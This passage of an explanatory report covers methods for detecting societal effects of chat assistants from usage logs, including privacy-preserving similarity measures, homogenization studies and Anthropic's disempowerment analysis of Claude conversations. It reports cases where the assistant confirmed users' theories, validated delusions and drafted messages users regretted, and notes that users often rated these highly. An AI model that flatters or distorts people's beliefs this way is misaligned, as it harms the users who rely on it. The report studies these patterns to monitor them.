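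ChatGPT's users are changing in this way. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the share of messages from people aged 35 or older grew by more than 10 percentage points in a year in both France and Czechia. An analyst can adjust for such a shift by calculating the rate in each group, then averaging the rates, weighted by each group's size in a fixed starting month. In the invented example, this would keep the overall rate at 0.056%. But the adjustment works only for traits the company knows. OpenAI has the ages users report and guesses gender from first names, and an analyst couldn't use either to detect an influx of lonely or recently divorced people.

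Another approach is to track groups of people who joined at the same time. Chatterji and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of the growth in non-work messages came from changes within these groups, not from new groups replacing old ones. This requires only one more fact about each message, its sender's sign-up date. It does not fully solve the problem, because people leave. If employers gave some of the people who joined in 2024 a separate work account, a larger share of that group's remaining messages would be personal, even if no one had changed what they asked.

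New products can also change a topic's share of messages without changing how often people raise it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) notes that the data exclude Codex, the company's coding agent, which is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. Technical help had already fallen from nearly 12% of messages to 5% in the year to mid-2025. If seven of every 100 messages move to another product, a topic that accounted for two of the 100 goes from 2% to 2.15% of the remainder, a 7.5% rise in share, even though people send as many messages about it as before. A new feature can instead lower the share of other topics. After OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, messages about images and other media grew to 7.8% of the total, which reduced the combined share of everything else. Publishing the number of messages per user alongside the shares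 would help distinguish these shifts from changes in how often people raise a topic.

Trends in rated conversations are especially hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common among those that users had rated, but they caution that different people may have started giving feedback. If users involved in a rare behavior became twice as likely to rate their conversations, its share of rated conversations would nearly double, even if the behavior itself were no more common. Sampling from all conversations avoids this problem.

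### Following the same users

An analyst can rule out new users as the cause of a trend by following the same people over time. Participants in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study exported their complete ChatGPT histories, and a program on their own computers removed names and contact details before upload. The researchers selected 449 people with at least 30 conversations spanning at least a year and compared each person's first three active months with their last three. The two periods were typically 20 months apart.

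The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings, statements or reflections rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12.0 to 15.3). It rose for 81% of the participants, so the increase did not come from new users with different habits. Requests for information fell by 10.6 points and requests to perform a task fell by 3.0 points.

ChatGPT's own contribution is less clear. As people gain experience with an assistant, new models and features are released and their own lives change. Comparing people who started at different times does not fully separate the effect of experience from the effects of these other changes. In this study, the habits of earlier and later starters moved in parallel over the same calendar months, which could mean that the same outside events affected them all, or that experience had the same steady effect on everyone.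 All the participants used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group of non-users. The selection also excluded people who had tried it briefly and stopped.

A company that wants to track individual users over time needs a lasting identifier for each person and, if it uses differential privacy, a privacy budget for each person. It could reduce the privacy risk by labeling each conversation on arrival and storing only the label, the month and the identifier. A leak of these records would expose no conversation text, though a label such as "asked the assistant to make a major decision" could still be sensitive. The company also couldn't relabel old conversations with a better classifier, so it would need to choose its questions carefully at the start.

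### Giving some people access earlier

If a feature reaches some people before others, those still waiting can show what would have happened without it. Suppose that café owners in one region get a naming tool six months before owners in another. Over those months, the share of new cafés with a pun in the name rises from 10% to 18% in the first region and from 10% to 13% in the second. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

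(18 − 10) − (13 − 10) = 5 percentage points

Researchers used this kind of gap in access to study an AI writing tool on a petition platform. The calculation assumes that the two regions would have changed by the same amount without the launch. That may be wrong if a company launches first where interest is already growing, so the analyst should check whether the regions were changing by similar amounts in the months before the launch.

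Slow effects create a further problem once everyone has access. If the tool adds one percentage point for every month people have it, the share rises by six points between months 6 and 12 in both the second region, which gets the tool at month 6, and the first, where the effect is still growing. Subtracting one change from the other gives zero, even though the tool caused the whole rise in each region. Only people who do not yet have the tool make a valid comparison, so a six-month gap between rollouts lets researchers measure at most six months of influence.

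This design needs only four totals, one for each region before and after the launch, so nobody has to link one person's conversations. However, the privacy noise in the four totals adds up. With ε = 0.1 for each conversation and about 190 cases in each total, the combined noise would typically change the result by about 28 cases, about as much as sampling error would. The smallest detectable effect would then be about 40% larger than it would be with sampling error alone.

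The harder requirement is an outcome that can be measured in both regions. If the second region has no access to the assistant, it has no conversations to analyze, and the analyst needs another source, such as a register of new businesses. If both regions have the assistant but only one has the new tool, the analyst can compare conversations from the two.

### Withholding a feature at random

A company can avoid relying on similar regions by assigning a feature at random. Suppose it switches off the assistant's memory of earlier conversations for a random 1% of accounts for six months. The two groups should be alike at the start apart from chance differences, so a later difference that is too large to be chance is an effect of offering memory. If only 30% of the people who have memory use it, and offering it has no effect on the rest, an average difference of one percentage point between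 the groups implies a difference of about 3.3 points among those who use it.

The size of the small group without the feature limits the precision of the comparison. If that group supplies 250,000 conversations and the company compares them with a much larger sample from everyone else, the smallest relative difference it can reliably detect at a rate of 0.076% is about 20%, compared with 29% for two samples of 250,000. Enlarging the larger sample further would hardly help. To detect smaller differences, the company would have to withhold the feature from more people or wait longer.

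Comparing accounts with and without the memory feature lets an analyst study a cumulative effect without linking anyone's conversations, which is a major advantage for privacy. If the groups were alike at the start, comparing their conversations from the sixth month can show the effect of six months with memory. The only fact the privacy system needs to attach to each conversation is whether the account has the feature. In a system like Google's, the user's phone could add this before encrypting the data.

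The groups may not stay alike, however. If memory encourages dependent users to stay while others leave, the two groups' conversations in the sixth month will come from different kinds of people. The company should also count how many of the original accounts in each group are still active. This requires keeping a list of accounts for the whole experiment, but not a history of what anyone discussed. The company would still need a survey to measure lasting changes in the beliefs of people who left, because conversations cannot show what happened to them.

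Random withholding can also miss effects that spread between people. A café owner without a naming tool may copy the names on her street or deliberately avoid them, and either choice changes the comparison. The company could reduce this problem by assigning whole towns instead of single accounts, but people in the same town tend to resemble one another. If each town has 1,000 users and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.01, the company needs about 11 times as many users for the same precision (1 + 999 × 0.01).

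## Detecting homogenization across users

An analyst looking for homogenization has to compare conversations with each other, because variety, unlike prevalence, cannot be measured one conversation at a time. The assistant's replies can become more alike even while people keep asking about the same mix of topics, so the topic breakdowns that most monitoring tools already report are not enough.

### Three measures of variety

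Topic entropy shows how evenly conversations divide among topics. If pₖ is the share of conversations on topic k, then

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

and the exponential of H is the effective number of topics. Four equally common topics give an effective number of 4, and the number is lower if one of them dominates.

Mean pairwise similarity uses embeddings instead of topics. It is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of all pairs of texts. Cosine similarity is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

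Effective rank estimates how many independent directions the embeddings vary in. The calculation finds the perpendicular directions along which texts differ from the average text and measures each direction's share of the total variation. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of those shares.

Suppose half of an assistant's users want a café name and half want a cover letter. Two replies have a similarity of 0 if they are on different topics, 0.7 if they are on the same topic but use different ideas, and 1 if they use the same idea. In January, the replies on each topic divide evenly among four ideas. By December, all the replies on a topic use the same idea.

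| Measure | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Topic entropy | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Effective number of topics | 2 | 2 |
| Mean pairwise similarity | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Effective rank | 3.7 | 1.0 |

Topic entropy stays the same because the requests have not changed. Mean pairwise similarity rises, but it can also rise when only the mix of topics changes. For example, it would have risen from 0.39 to 0.45 if café requests had grown to 70% of the total and every topic had kept its four ideas. An analyst can remove the effect of topic mix by calculating similarity within each topic and averaging the results with fixed weights.

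Similarity and effective rank sometimes give different results. By similarity, metaphors about time were among the least varied that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, but by effective rank they were among the most varied. Most answers stayed close to the river metaphor, but the small differences between them pointed in many directions. Effective rank counts the directions of differences and ignores their size, so similarity better shows whether replies are concentrating on one idea.

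The analyst also has to distinguish variety across users from variety within one person's conversations. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that participants used ChatGPT for a wider range of topics over time. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied 7,955 WildChat users and found that each person's opening prompts grew more alike, with people reusing a few phrasings for many different tasks. Neither result shows whether people were becoming more like each other. Sampling one conversation per user keeps one person's habits from counting as similarity between people.

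### What clusters leave out

A tool like Clio could miss this kind of convergence because it clusters short summaries, which leave out most of a text's style. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) gives an example from code submitted to Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Such code often sets a random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a calculation with random steps repeatable. Programmers had long favored 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Among submissions that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 40% when ChatGPT came out to 91.9% by May 2026. A two-sentence summary of a request for code would be unlikely to mention the seed.

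Aggregation thresholds hide rare material, so they also hide its disappearance. Suppose 100,000 conversations cover 80 large topics with 1,000 conversations each and 2,000 rare topics with 10 each, and the tool shows only topics with at least 25 conversations. If the rare topics disappear and their users spread evenly over the large ones, the effective number of topics falls from 251 to 80, but the tool shows 80 equally common topics before and after. Publishing the share of conversations the tool withholds, which falls from 20% to zero, would reveal the change without exposing any rare topic.

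Real answers can have a long tail of this kind. Schaeffer and colleagues labeled 2,150 metaphors about time that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models. They found 144 comparisons, of which 115 appeared in fewer than 20 answers, so a threshold of 20 would have hidden four-fifths of them.

A tool also misses variety when it gives each conversation only one label. In their own collection of 750 metaphors, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 132 answers offered several metaphors to choose from. The effective number was 6.2 when they counted every comparison in every answer, but only 1.9 among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor. If an assistant stopped offering alternatives, its users would see much less variety, but a tool that recorded one idea per conversation might show no change.

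### A private measure of similarity

An analyst can measure mean pairwise similarity without publishing any clusters. The first step is to scale every embedding to length 1, so that the cosine similarity of two embeddings is simply their dot product, xᵢ·xⱼ. If x̄ is the average of all n embeddings, then

‖x̄‖² = (1/n Σᵢ xᵢ) · (1/n Σⱼ xⱼ) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ·xⱼ

The right-hand side is the mean similarity over all pairs, including each text paired with itself. The average embedding is longer when the embeddings point in similar directions, because they cancel less. Schaeffer and colleagues use the same identity and correct for the self-pairs. The correction matters with 50 texts, but with 250,000 it changes a similarity of 0.24 by only 0.000003.

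The company can then add noise to the average embedding. Suppose 250,000 users contribute one conversation each, every embedding has 768 numbers, and the company wants differential privacy with ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million. Two embeddings of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so replacing one person's conversation moves the average by at most 2/n, or 0.000008. The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise to each of the 768 numbers. By the formula in *Perturb-and-Project* (2024), its standard deviation is

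σ = (2/n) × √(2 ln(2/δ)) / ε = 0.000008 × 5.39 / 0.5 ≈ 0.000086

The noise adds an expected 768σ², or about 0.000006, to the squared length of the average embedding, and the company can subtract this because it knows σ. A larger random error remains because the noise may point with the average or against it. For a similarity of 0.24, this error is typically 2 × √0.24 × σ, or about 0.00008. Squaring the length, like writing Urania's descriptions, uses none of the privacy budget, by a rule that *ScoreShield* (2026) states formally.

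Smaller groups need much more noise:

| Users in the group | Expected increase, which the analyst can subtract | Typical random error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 0.000006 | 0.00008 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.03 |

For the full sample, sampling variation would probably matter more than the privacy noise. If the similarity between a reply and the average embedding typically varies by 0.1, sampling adds an error of about 0.0004. For a single topic with 1,000 users, the privacy noise would typically change the difference between two months by about 0.04, enough to hide a moderate effect.

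A company that needs only the similarity can get a more accurate result by adding noise to that number alone. Replacing a conversation changes the squared length of the average embedding by at most 4/n, so Laplace noise with ε = 0.5 would give a typical error of about 0.00005 for 250,000 users and 0.01 for 1,000. Publishing the noisy average embedding would instead let an analyst compare groups, because the dot product of two groups' averages is the mean similarity between members of one and members of the other. The analyst could check whether, for example, French and Brazilian users' replies were converging.

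These figures assume that the number of users in each group is public, that software forces every embedding to length 1, and that nobody contributes twice to the same release. The estimates are somewhat cautious in one respect, because *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) found that newer versions of the mechanism estimate averages more accurately than the classical ones. The company also has to embed the assistant's actual replies, not summaries, and use the same embedding model for the whole series.

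A system must still add up the exact embeddings before noise is added. Sealed hardware could do this. In principle, so could the encryption Google developed for its SafetyCore service, which lets a server add numbers without decrypting them. A phone would need only a small embedding model. For a large population, interpreting the similarity measurement is a bigger obstacle than the privacy noise.

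### What a rise in similarity means

Cosine similarity is only a modest guide to whether two answers share an idea. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the ideas in answers to 15 prompts, then checked how well similarity predicted the labels. A pair of answers that shared an idea had a higher similarity than a pair that did not about 73% of the time (chance is 50%). Average similarity is also ambiguous, since 0.8 might mean that every answer is a mild rewording of the others, or that most are nearly identical and a few are completely different.

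Effective rank can be misleading too. The instruction to write as a poet raised the effective rank of the pooled answers from 44 to 120 but hardly changed the number of different ideas. More varied vocabulary and sentence structure could have produced most of that rise.

For this reason, it would also help to track the share of replies within a topic that use the most common idea. A language model can label the replies, and because the totals are simple counts, the company can add a little noise to them. Labeling is difficult because someone must decide whether, for example, a river and a tide are the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend collecting human judgments of similarity on matched sets of responses and checking which automatic measure matches those judgments best. Nobody has yet done this for current models at the scale of real open-ended requests.

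### Models that answer alike

Homogenization could extend beyond any one company's users. Jiang and colleagues gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from WildChat, collected 50 answers per model to each request, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. The average similarity of one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth.

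Some of this similarity arises because the answers respond to the same question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that between 20% and 32% of answer pairs with different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of all their pairs did, under a sampling method meant to increase variety. Convergence on the same ideas probably explains part of the gap, although neither study had human answers for comparison.

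Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 25 models' answers to each request and selected the 50 most similar to each other. These came from about eight different models on average. They would all have come from one model if every model had its own distinct style, and from about 22 if the models were interchangeable. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what 25 independent writers would produce, but it suggests that a company could measure stable variety among its own replies and miss that they were becoming more like a competitor's. Two companies could check for this by exchanging noisy average embeddings if both used the same embedding model.

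These experiments measure what models write when they all receive the same request. Real users word their requests differently, add details about themselves and reject some of the answers, so studies of finished work are better evidence about people.

### Petitions and contest code

The clearest causal evidence comes from Change.org, a petition site that added an AI writing tool in 2023. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) compares the United States, Britain and Canada with Australia, which got full access 11 weeks later. The researchers embedded every petition and calculated the mean similarity of all pairs posted in the same country and week. The mean was 0.240 before the tool, and access raised it by 0.056 (95% confidence interval 0.049 to 0.063), or 23%. This increase is more than 600 times the typical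 privacy error calculated above for 250,000 users.

The figure measures the effect of having access to the tool, not the effect of using it. The researchers estimate that people with access used the tool to write over half of the petitions they posted. If the share was exactly half, a quarter of all pairs would consist of two AI-written petitions. If the convergence happened only within those pairs, their similarity would have risen by about 0.22. Mean pairwise similarity can therefore grow faster than adoption. In this simple case, going from half of writers using the tool to all of them would quadruple the rise in mean similarity.

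The vocabulary of individual petitions became more varied, and independent raters scored petitions written with access to the tool higher for quality and persuasiveness. However, the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days did not rise, and may have fallen slightly.

Corpus and colleagues had not included similarity in their preregistered plan, but the estimate is precise, and petitions in the different countries had followed similar trends before the launch. The result does not show whether petitions became more alike in wording or in subject. Access also added about 54 words to petitions with a median length of 110, and "implement" and "establish" became more common in titles that had relied on "stop" and "let". A shared template could produce much of the increase in similarity even if people were petitioning for the same variety of causes as before.

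Burtch's study of Kaggle measures similarity in wording separately from similarity in ideas. It covers 61,565 submissions to 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026, and compares people working on the same problem. One measure compares the literal text of the code. The other uses embeddings from a model built for code search, which in Burtch's tests grouped programs by method even when their variable names differed.

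After ChatGPT's release, the average distance between submissions in literal text began to shrink by 0.0017 a month relative to the earlier trend, from a starting level of 0.78. The distance in method showed no clear change, with an estimated fall of 0.0007 a month (95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.0021 to a rise of 0.0006). That interval includes a decline as fast as the one in the text, so this result alone is weak evidence that methods stayed diverse. Effective rank is stronger evidence because it fell clearly for the text, while for method the estimate was a slight rise and the interval excluded all but a very small decline.

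The pattern also appeared among contestants who had competed before ChatGPT, so new arrivals do not explain it. Contests with more signs of AI use did have slightly more similar methods. For each additional 10 percentage points of AI use, the distance was 0.017 smaller in text and 0.009 smaller in method (p = 0.028).

Burtch suggests that people converge on the choices they leave to the assistant. A Kaggle contestant may specify the learning algorithm but not the seed or the variable names. This fits the finding that variable names and data-loading routines converged most, while calls to machine-learning algorithms did not converge. It also suggests that ideas could converge if people start delegating them. Ideas may converge less on Kaggle than elsewhere, because its leaderboards reward people for finding something their rivals missed, and someone writing a cover letter gets no such feedback.

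### Trends in chat logs

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for homogenization in what users write to a chatbot. In the feedback loop they propose, an assistant learns from its users' beliefs and the users treat its answers as independent evidence, so everyone counts the same beliefs twice. In their mathematical model, N − 1 users trust the assistant to a degree λ₂, and it trusts each of them to a degree λ₁. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group settles on a false belief. With 100 users, this happens if both λ₁ and λ₂ exceed 0.1. The model leaves out fact-checking and other outside sources, which could break the loop.

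To test the idea, they analyzed about a year of WildChat, with 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users. A language model extracted the concepts from users' messages, and an algorithm arranged 5.4 million of them in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends and general categories near the root. Their main measure, lineage diversity, takes random pairs of concepts and finds the smallest category that contains both. If the whole tree has T concepts and that category has S, then

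diversity = 1 − ln(average of T/S) / ln T

Pairs of concepts that share only the root score 1, and identical concepts score 0. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, the score would be 0.5 if the smallest category shared by each pair contained 100 concepts. Unlike topic entropy, this measure counts two kinds of café as closer together than a café and a court case.

For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, diversity fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. WildChat switched to a newer version of a model on three dates, and each time the trend in diversity turned downward on the main measure. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity. In that analysis, all six measures suggested a loss of diversity after new versions, but only two results, including the one for topic entropy, were statistically significant.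 The result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

Slow trends could explain a gradual decline more easily than a sudden turn at a version change. But a new version can also attract different users or make new tasks possible. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and note that AI companies could test the idea much better with randomized experiments on their own users.

Another reason for caution about WildChat comes from *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), which compared it with the logs of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, including those of about 12,000 people followed individually. WildChat greatly overrepresented expert users and contained many automated requests that repeated the same template. In the Copilot data, the population changed about three times as much as individuals did, mainly because newer users behaved differently from earlier ones. The arrival of new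 users could likewise make a public log less diverse.

Researchers can also estimate topic entropy from providers' own figures. At Microsoft, Hicke and Tomlinson sorted Copilot conversations into nine kinds of request. Between April and September 2024, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2%, while research questions rose from 12.7% to 19.2% and requests to write text from 6.1% to 11.6%. If the five kinds they report less fully are counted as one category, the effective number of kinds of request rose from about 3.2 to 3.7. By this rough measure, people were using Copilot for a wider mix of purposes. The measure does not show whether Copilot's answers were becoming more alike. Checking that would require a company to publish how similar replies are within each topic.

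### Assistance that preserves variety

How people use an assistant can matter as much as whether they use one. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had a model revise each of 1,375 student essays under three different prompts. Variance in the essays' cohesion fell by 70% to 78%, but their range of perspectives widened. The depth of their arguments converged under some prompts and became more varied under more specific ones. No student took part in the revisions, and another model scored the essays, so the study shows how prompts can change a text but not how students would use an assistant.

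*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment in which participants wrote essays alone, with one general assistant, or with two assistants that had different roles. Both kinds of assistance improved the essays, but the writers with two assistants kept more variety in their ideas than those with one. A company could therefore find that homogenization depends on a product decision it can reverse.

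Software agents may match the variety of human experts. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents a question about immigration and support for social policy that 73 teams of researchers had already analyzed with the same data. Over 20 runs each, Codex tried about as many statistical models per run as a human team, and Claude Code nearly three times as many. None of the agents' models exactly matched a human team's. But trying many models in one run does not guarantee that different users' runs will differ, and Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs.

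Together with the Kaggle results, these studies give good reason not to assume that AI use always narrows ideas. They also make a single company-wide measure of similarity less useful, because it could stay flat while cover letters became more alike and essays became more varied. Analysts would need separate figures for each kind of task, but privacy noise becomes a problem in these smaller groups.

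### Baselines and finished work

A company's logs contain only conversations with its assistant, so they cannot show how varied people's work would have been without it. A new user's first message is the closest they have to unassisted writing, but it would ask for a cover letter, for example, rather than contain one. Change.org and Kaggle did have data for this comparison. Change.org had two years of petitions by people in four countries, some with access to an AI tool and some without, and Kaggle had code from before ChatGPT existed.

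An early baseline matters because the change may be fastest at the start. In the model of Thejaswi and colleagues, each writer moves part of the way toward a blend of their own preferred style and the assistant's at every step. If writers close 20% of the remaining gap each month, 93% of the shift happens within a year. Variety then settles at a lower level, though not necessarily zero, because people keep some of their own preferences. A company that began measuring after that first year would see little further change and could conclude that nothing had happened.

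Unassisted human answers are also hard to collect now. Kumar and colleagues recruited 614 people online for their mathematics experiment, but only 315 passed checks for attention and authenticity. The researchers suspect that automated agents caused many of the failures. Older texts avoid this problem, but people did not write them in response to the requests assistants receive today.

Logs also end before the work is finished. If users reject replies or rewrite half of them, the similarity of replies overstates the similarity of what people publish. The reverse can also happen, for example if the assistant offers everyone a varied list and most people pick the same item. Logs from an assistant inside a text editor or a coding tool can record more of these choices than logs from a chat window. For other uses, someone has to compare the replies with what people publish.

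## Detecting influence that builds up over many conversations

An analyst can measure homogenization by comparing texts. Cumulative influence is harder to measure because it changes a person, and most monitoring tools count conversations rather than people. *Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma and colleagues, was the first large-scale attempt to find signs of such influence in real use. They ran Clio on 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

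### Defining the potential for harm

Sharma and colleagues consider people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. In one of their examples, a woman is deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature against her own values, or draft a public comment that misstates her position. Losing a skill does not count in itself, so a person who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered. This definition is narrower than cumulative influence, which includes any lasting change in someone's habits.

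The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mainly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could lead to one of these harms, on a four-level scale from none to severe. For beliefs, it is mild if Claude lets a minor factual error pass and severe if it confirms a delusion. For actions, it is mild if a user asks "should I send this now?" and severe if they hand over many decisions in several areas of life. The researchers also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: the user's vulnerability, emotional attachment to Claude, reliance on it, and treatment of it as an authority.

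A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with almost no bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user's regret. It then summarized the relevant behavior, and Clio grouped the summaries into clusters. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

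| What Claude rated | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
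| Treating Claude as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. Rates vary widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. For software development, which came up in about 40% of conversations, the figure was below 1%. A surge in coding conversations would therefore lower the overall rate even if the rate within each subject stayed the same.

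Signs of actual harm were rarer. Claude flagged 0.048% of conversations because the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% because the user seemed to have acted against their values. Some of the latter had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". Claude found no cases of distorted value judgments. These figures are probably too low, because Claude could detect harm only if the user revealed it in the same conversation.

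### How far to trust the ratings

When people rated some of the same conversations, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of theirs. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The screening step kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. The missed conversations alone would make the published rates about a tenth too low, though false positives would push them up.

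The clusters also exposed a problem with the flagging. Among conversations Claude flagged because the user treated it as an authority, the second most common pattern was the reverse, with users telling Claude to call them "Master" or act as their servant. Sharma and colleagues treat their results as a broad picture of what happens rather than as precise rates.

The study could observe influence building up only within a single conversation. In most of the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, the distortion grew over time. A user proposed a theory, Claude confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. Conversations about value judgments and actions were more often stable, with the user asking for one verdict or script after another.

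But the ratings depend on how people split their questions across conversations. Suppose the café owner asks Claude in one chat whether to hire a baker, in another whether to apologize to her sister, and in a third whether to sell her house. Each chat might be rated mild or moderate. If she asked all three questions in one long chat, along with a dozen others, Claude could rate it severe, because the severe level requires many decisions across different areas of life. Some of the most dependent users may therefore appear in the data only as separate mild cases.

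### A rise among rated conversations

One week of data cannot show a trend, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. To look further back, Sharma and colleagues used conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which the company keeps longer. They sampled more than 500,000 of these, dating from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Signs of actual harm also rose that summer, then fell again.

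Sensitive subjects became more common, but that explains only part of the increase, because the rates within those subjects rose too. The increase began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it happened gradually over several months, and an effect of the models alone should have appeared at once. Users may also have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles, which would make more conversations look risky even if Claude's influence on people had not changed.

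Better models could have produced the rise by giving people less to complain about. Suppose that out of 100 rated conversations, 5 are potentially disempowering and 40 are complaints about failed tasks. If a new model halves the complaints, the total falls to 80, and the disempowering share rises from 5% to 6.25% even though there are still only 5 such conversations. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

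### Approval before and after regret

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and this held for all three kinds. When a user's value judgments or actions seemed to have actually been distorted, approval was well below average, partly because regret was one of the signs Claude looked for. But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still approved more often than average.

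Preference data can therefore reflect a bad outcome only if the person notices it and comes back to report it. Someone who regrets a message she sent to her sister can lower her rating, but someone who now wrongly believes her sister is plotting against her has no reason to, and may be grateful to the assistant for the warning. Asking for ratings later would help in the first case but perhaps not at all in the second.

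It is less certain that users preferred the harmful behavior itself, because the ratings applied to whole conversations. A user might have enjoyed a long, sympathetic exchange despite one reckless piece of advice. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues did check whether the pattern came from a few topics with generous raters, and found it across all topics.

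### Would a reward model discourage it?

In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues directly compared alternative answers to the same requests. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that ended with a request, such as a plea to be told what to do, that was likely to invite a disempowering answer. They kept the 360 that most often drew such answers from a model instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 ordinary answers to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which answers were disempowering.

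The researchers used a reward model to pick the best answer from groups of different sizes. The larger the group, the more the result reflects the reward model's scoring. Suppose half the answers to a request are disempowering. A reward model that always scored those answers below the others would pick one from a group of eight only if all eight were disempowering, which happens 0.4% of the time. A reward model whose scores were unrelated to disempowerment would pick a disempowering answer half the time.

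A standard reward model, trained to give high scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers, produced results much closer to those of the indifferent one. The share of disempowering answers did not clearly fall or substantially rise with larger groups. The reward model often failed to select better answers that were available, but its scores favored the harmful ones less strongly than the thumbs-up rates might suggest. Training on those scores would probably leave the behavior about as common as before.

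That conclusion applies only to one reward model and to requests chosen to cause trouble. The average could also be flat because the reward model scored disempowering answers higher for some requests and lower for others. The judge also sometimes classified the same advice differently because one answer had added a phrase such as "but you know best". Since the experiment compared single answers, it could not test whether a reward model would detect a pattern of advice that becomes harmful only over months.

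### What an average can hide

Sharma and colleagues had only single transcripts, so they could not tell whether a flagged user had been more independent a year earlier, or whether she acted on Claude's advice and mentioned it in a later chat. They recommend that future studies examine several sessions from the same user. Anthropic likewise says that its safeguards mostly check individual exchanges and so may miss patterns that emerge over time.

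The limit exists to protect privacy, and Anthropic would need to reassess its threat model if studies followed users over time. Even a sparse record can single someone out. If a company stored one rating per person per month on a four-level scale, nearly 17 million different records would be possible after a year. Most people would be rated "none" every month, but such a study is about the people with unusual records, which could single them out.

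Without linked records, an analyst might have only an average to go on. Suppose 1,000 people each have a score from 0 to 100 for how far they let an assistant make their decisions, and the average rises from 20 to 21 in a year. At least three different things could have happened:

| What happened | Total change | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 people rose by 1 point | 1,000 | 1 |
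| 20 people rose by 50 points, and nobody else changed | 1,000 | 1 |
| 300 people rose by 10 points, and 200 fell by 10 | 1,000 | 1 |

The rise in the first case might not matter to any individual, but it could matter to a society if it continued every year. In the second case, 20 people may need help. In the third, the average doesn't show how many people changed, or that many of them became more independent.

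Publishing the share of people who score above a high threshold, such as 60, would reveal the second case without linking anyone's records over time. But it would not reveal turnover, because if 20 people with high scores recovered while 20 others developed them, the share would be the same at the start and end of the year.

Rates per conversation are harder still to interpret, because they do not show how many people are involved. Severe reliance appeared in about 1 in 2,500 of the Claude conversations. If 2,500 people had 50 conversations each, 50 of the 125,000 conversations would be flagged at that rate. Those could come from 50 people with one flagged conversation each, or all from one person who could no longer manage without the assistant.

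### Following heavy users of ChatGPT

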